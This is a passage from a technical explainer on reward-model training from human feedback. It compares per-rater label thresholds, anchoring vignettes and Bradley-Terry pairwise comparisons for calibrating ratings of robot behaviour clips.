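Rater B gives the same label to better clips. The simplest version of the method replaces each label with the clip's position among the references, as in the last column. This requires no assumption about how often each label should appear, but it can lose detail. A clip that B calls "bad" could be as poor as the stumble or as good as the slow walk. A more elaborate version uses ordinal regression with thresholds that vary between raters.

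The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people apply the same criteria to the vignettes as to what they are really rating. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone sees the same level of quality in a given vignette, apart from random error (*Anchoring vignettes and self-assessed ratings*).

Response consistency is doubtful when people rate both themselves and strangers, but more plausible when they rate robots, because the reference clips look like all the others. Vignette equivalence may be harder to defend. If one rater cares about speed and another about smoothness, they may disagree about whether the steady run is better than the slow walk, and their difference in taste would then look like a difference in severity.

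Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that researchers have never formally tested many of the vignettes in use against these assumptions. *Slipping anchor?* proposes tests, including one for whether perceptions of the vignettes vary systematically with respondents' characteristics. Similarly, one could test whether experts and beginners see the same difference between two reference clips. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for choosing the most useful vignettes. A reference clip that every rater calls "bad" would reveal little about where their criteria differ.

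### A set of thresholds for each rater

With more shared clips, an engineer can estimate every rater's thresholds directly. If $q_i$ is the quality of clip *i* and $t_{rj}$ is rater *r*'s threshold between labels *j* and *j* + 1, the model is

$$\Pr(\text{rater } r \text{ gives clip } i \text{ label } j \text{ or lower}) = F(t_{rj}-q_i).$$

Unlike the basic Rasch model, this model can represent central tendency and extreme responding. Adding the same number to every quality and every threshold doesn't change the model's predictions, so the engineer has to fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average quality of the shared clips to 0.

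The main drawback is that several people must rate the same clips. If *F* is the logistic curve and the qualities are known, a threshold estimated from *N* shared clips has a standard error of at least $2/\sqrt{N}$. With 50 clips that is 0.28, and an error of that size can change the predicted chance of a label from 50% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes 200 clips. Twenty people rating the same 50 clips would produce 1,000 ratings but only 50 different examples of behaviour for training the reward model. If someone rarely uses a label, the engineer can pull that person's threshold towards the group's average, which makes the estimate more stable but may hide a real difference.

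### Comparing pairs of clips

Asking people which of two clips is better avoids criteria altogether. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability of preferring clip A to clip B as

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the clips' total rewards. There are no thresholds, and a severe rater and a lenient one can give identical answers. Rising standards needn't matter either, provided that people still agree with their earlier selves about which clip is better.

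Comparisons don't set an absolute reward level, because adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. If the engineer always compares clips from the same stage of training, the answers won't show whether the policy has improved. Comparing new clips with a few fixed reference clips would solve this. If a person considers one reference clip just good enough, the share of new clips that beat it measures progress against a stable standard.

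Comparisons also take longer. In White and colleagues' study, raters made 8.7 comparisons a minute, against 14 ratings. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, as does a rating when two labels are used equally often, so ratings provide up to 14 bits a minute and comparisons up to 8.7. But if 90% of the labels are "bad", a rating carries at most 0.47 bits, and the maximum for ratings falls to 6.6 bits a minute. It drops below the maximum for comparisons when the rarer label makes up less than about 15% of ratings. These are upper limits, and comparisons between two nearly identical falls may be mostly guesswork.

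AI raters have a similar difficulty with near-identical clips. Luu and colleagues cite evidence that models often report differences between clips that are equally good or bad. They also compared their rating method with one based on AI preferences, using the same number of queries for each. The preference method did about as well at opening a drawer but almost completely failed on the household tasks, where it had only 75 comparisons per task. The two methods used different losses as well as different questions, so this doesn't show that using preferences caused the failure.

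Ratings and comparisons can complement each other. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first, for fast learning, and then comparisons to refine the differences between clips with the same label. An engineer who needs an absolute cut-off could reverse the order, learning the reward from comparisons and then asking whether each of about 50 clips is acceptable.

### Matching the method to the purpose

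The most direct way to predict one rater's labels is to fit thresholds to that person's recent ratings by likelihood and check them on held-out ratings. Quantile matching is a reasonable shortcut if it predicts the held-out ratings equally well. Comparing the rater's labels for repeated clips shows how old the ratings used for fitting can safely be.

Pooling several raters requires shared clips or comparisons. Adding up everyone's label totals and matching once could produce thresholds that don't fit any individual rater. R4 could also combine raters if each set of clips came from a single person, so that one person's "ok" was never compared with another's "good". This would be easy to try on the published ratings, since Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant.

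To track quality over time, the engineer should set the thresholds once, then keep them and the score scale fixed. Anchor clips from every quality level can then show whether the rater or the reward model has drifted. If the rater's criteria have changed but the order of the clips hasn't, comparisons with fixed reference clips are the safer measure of progress.
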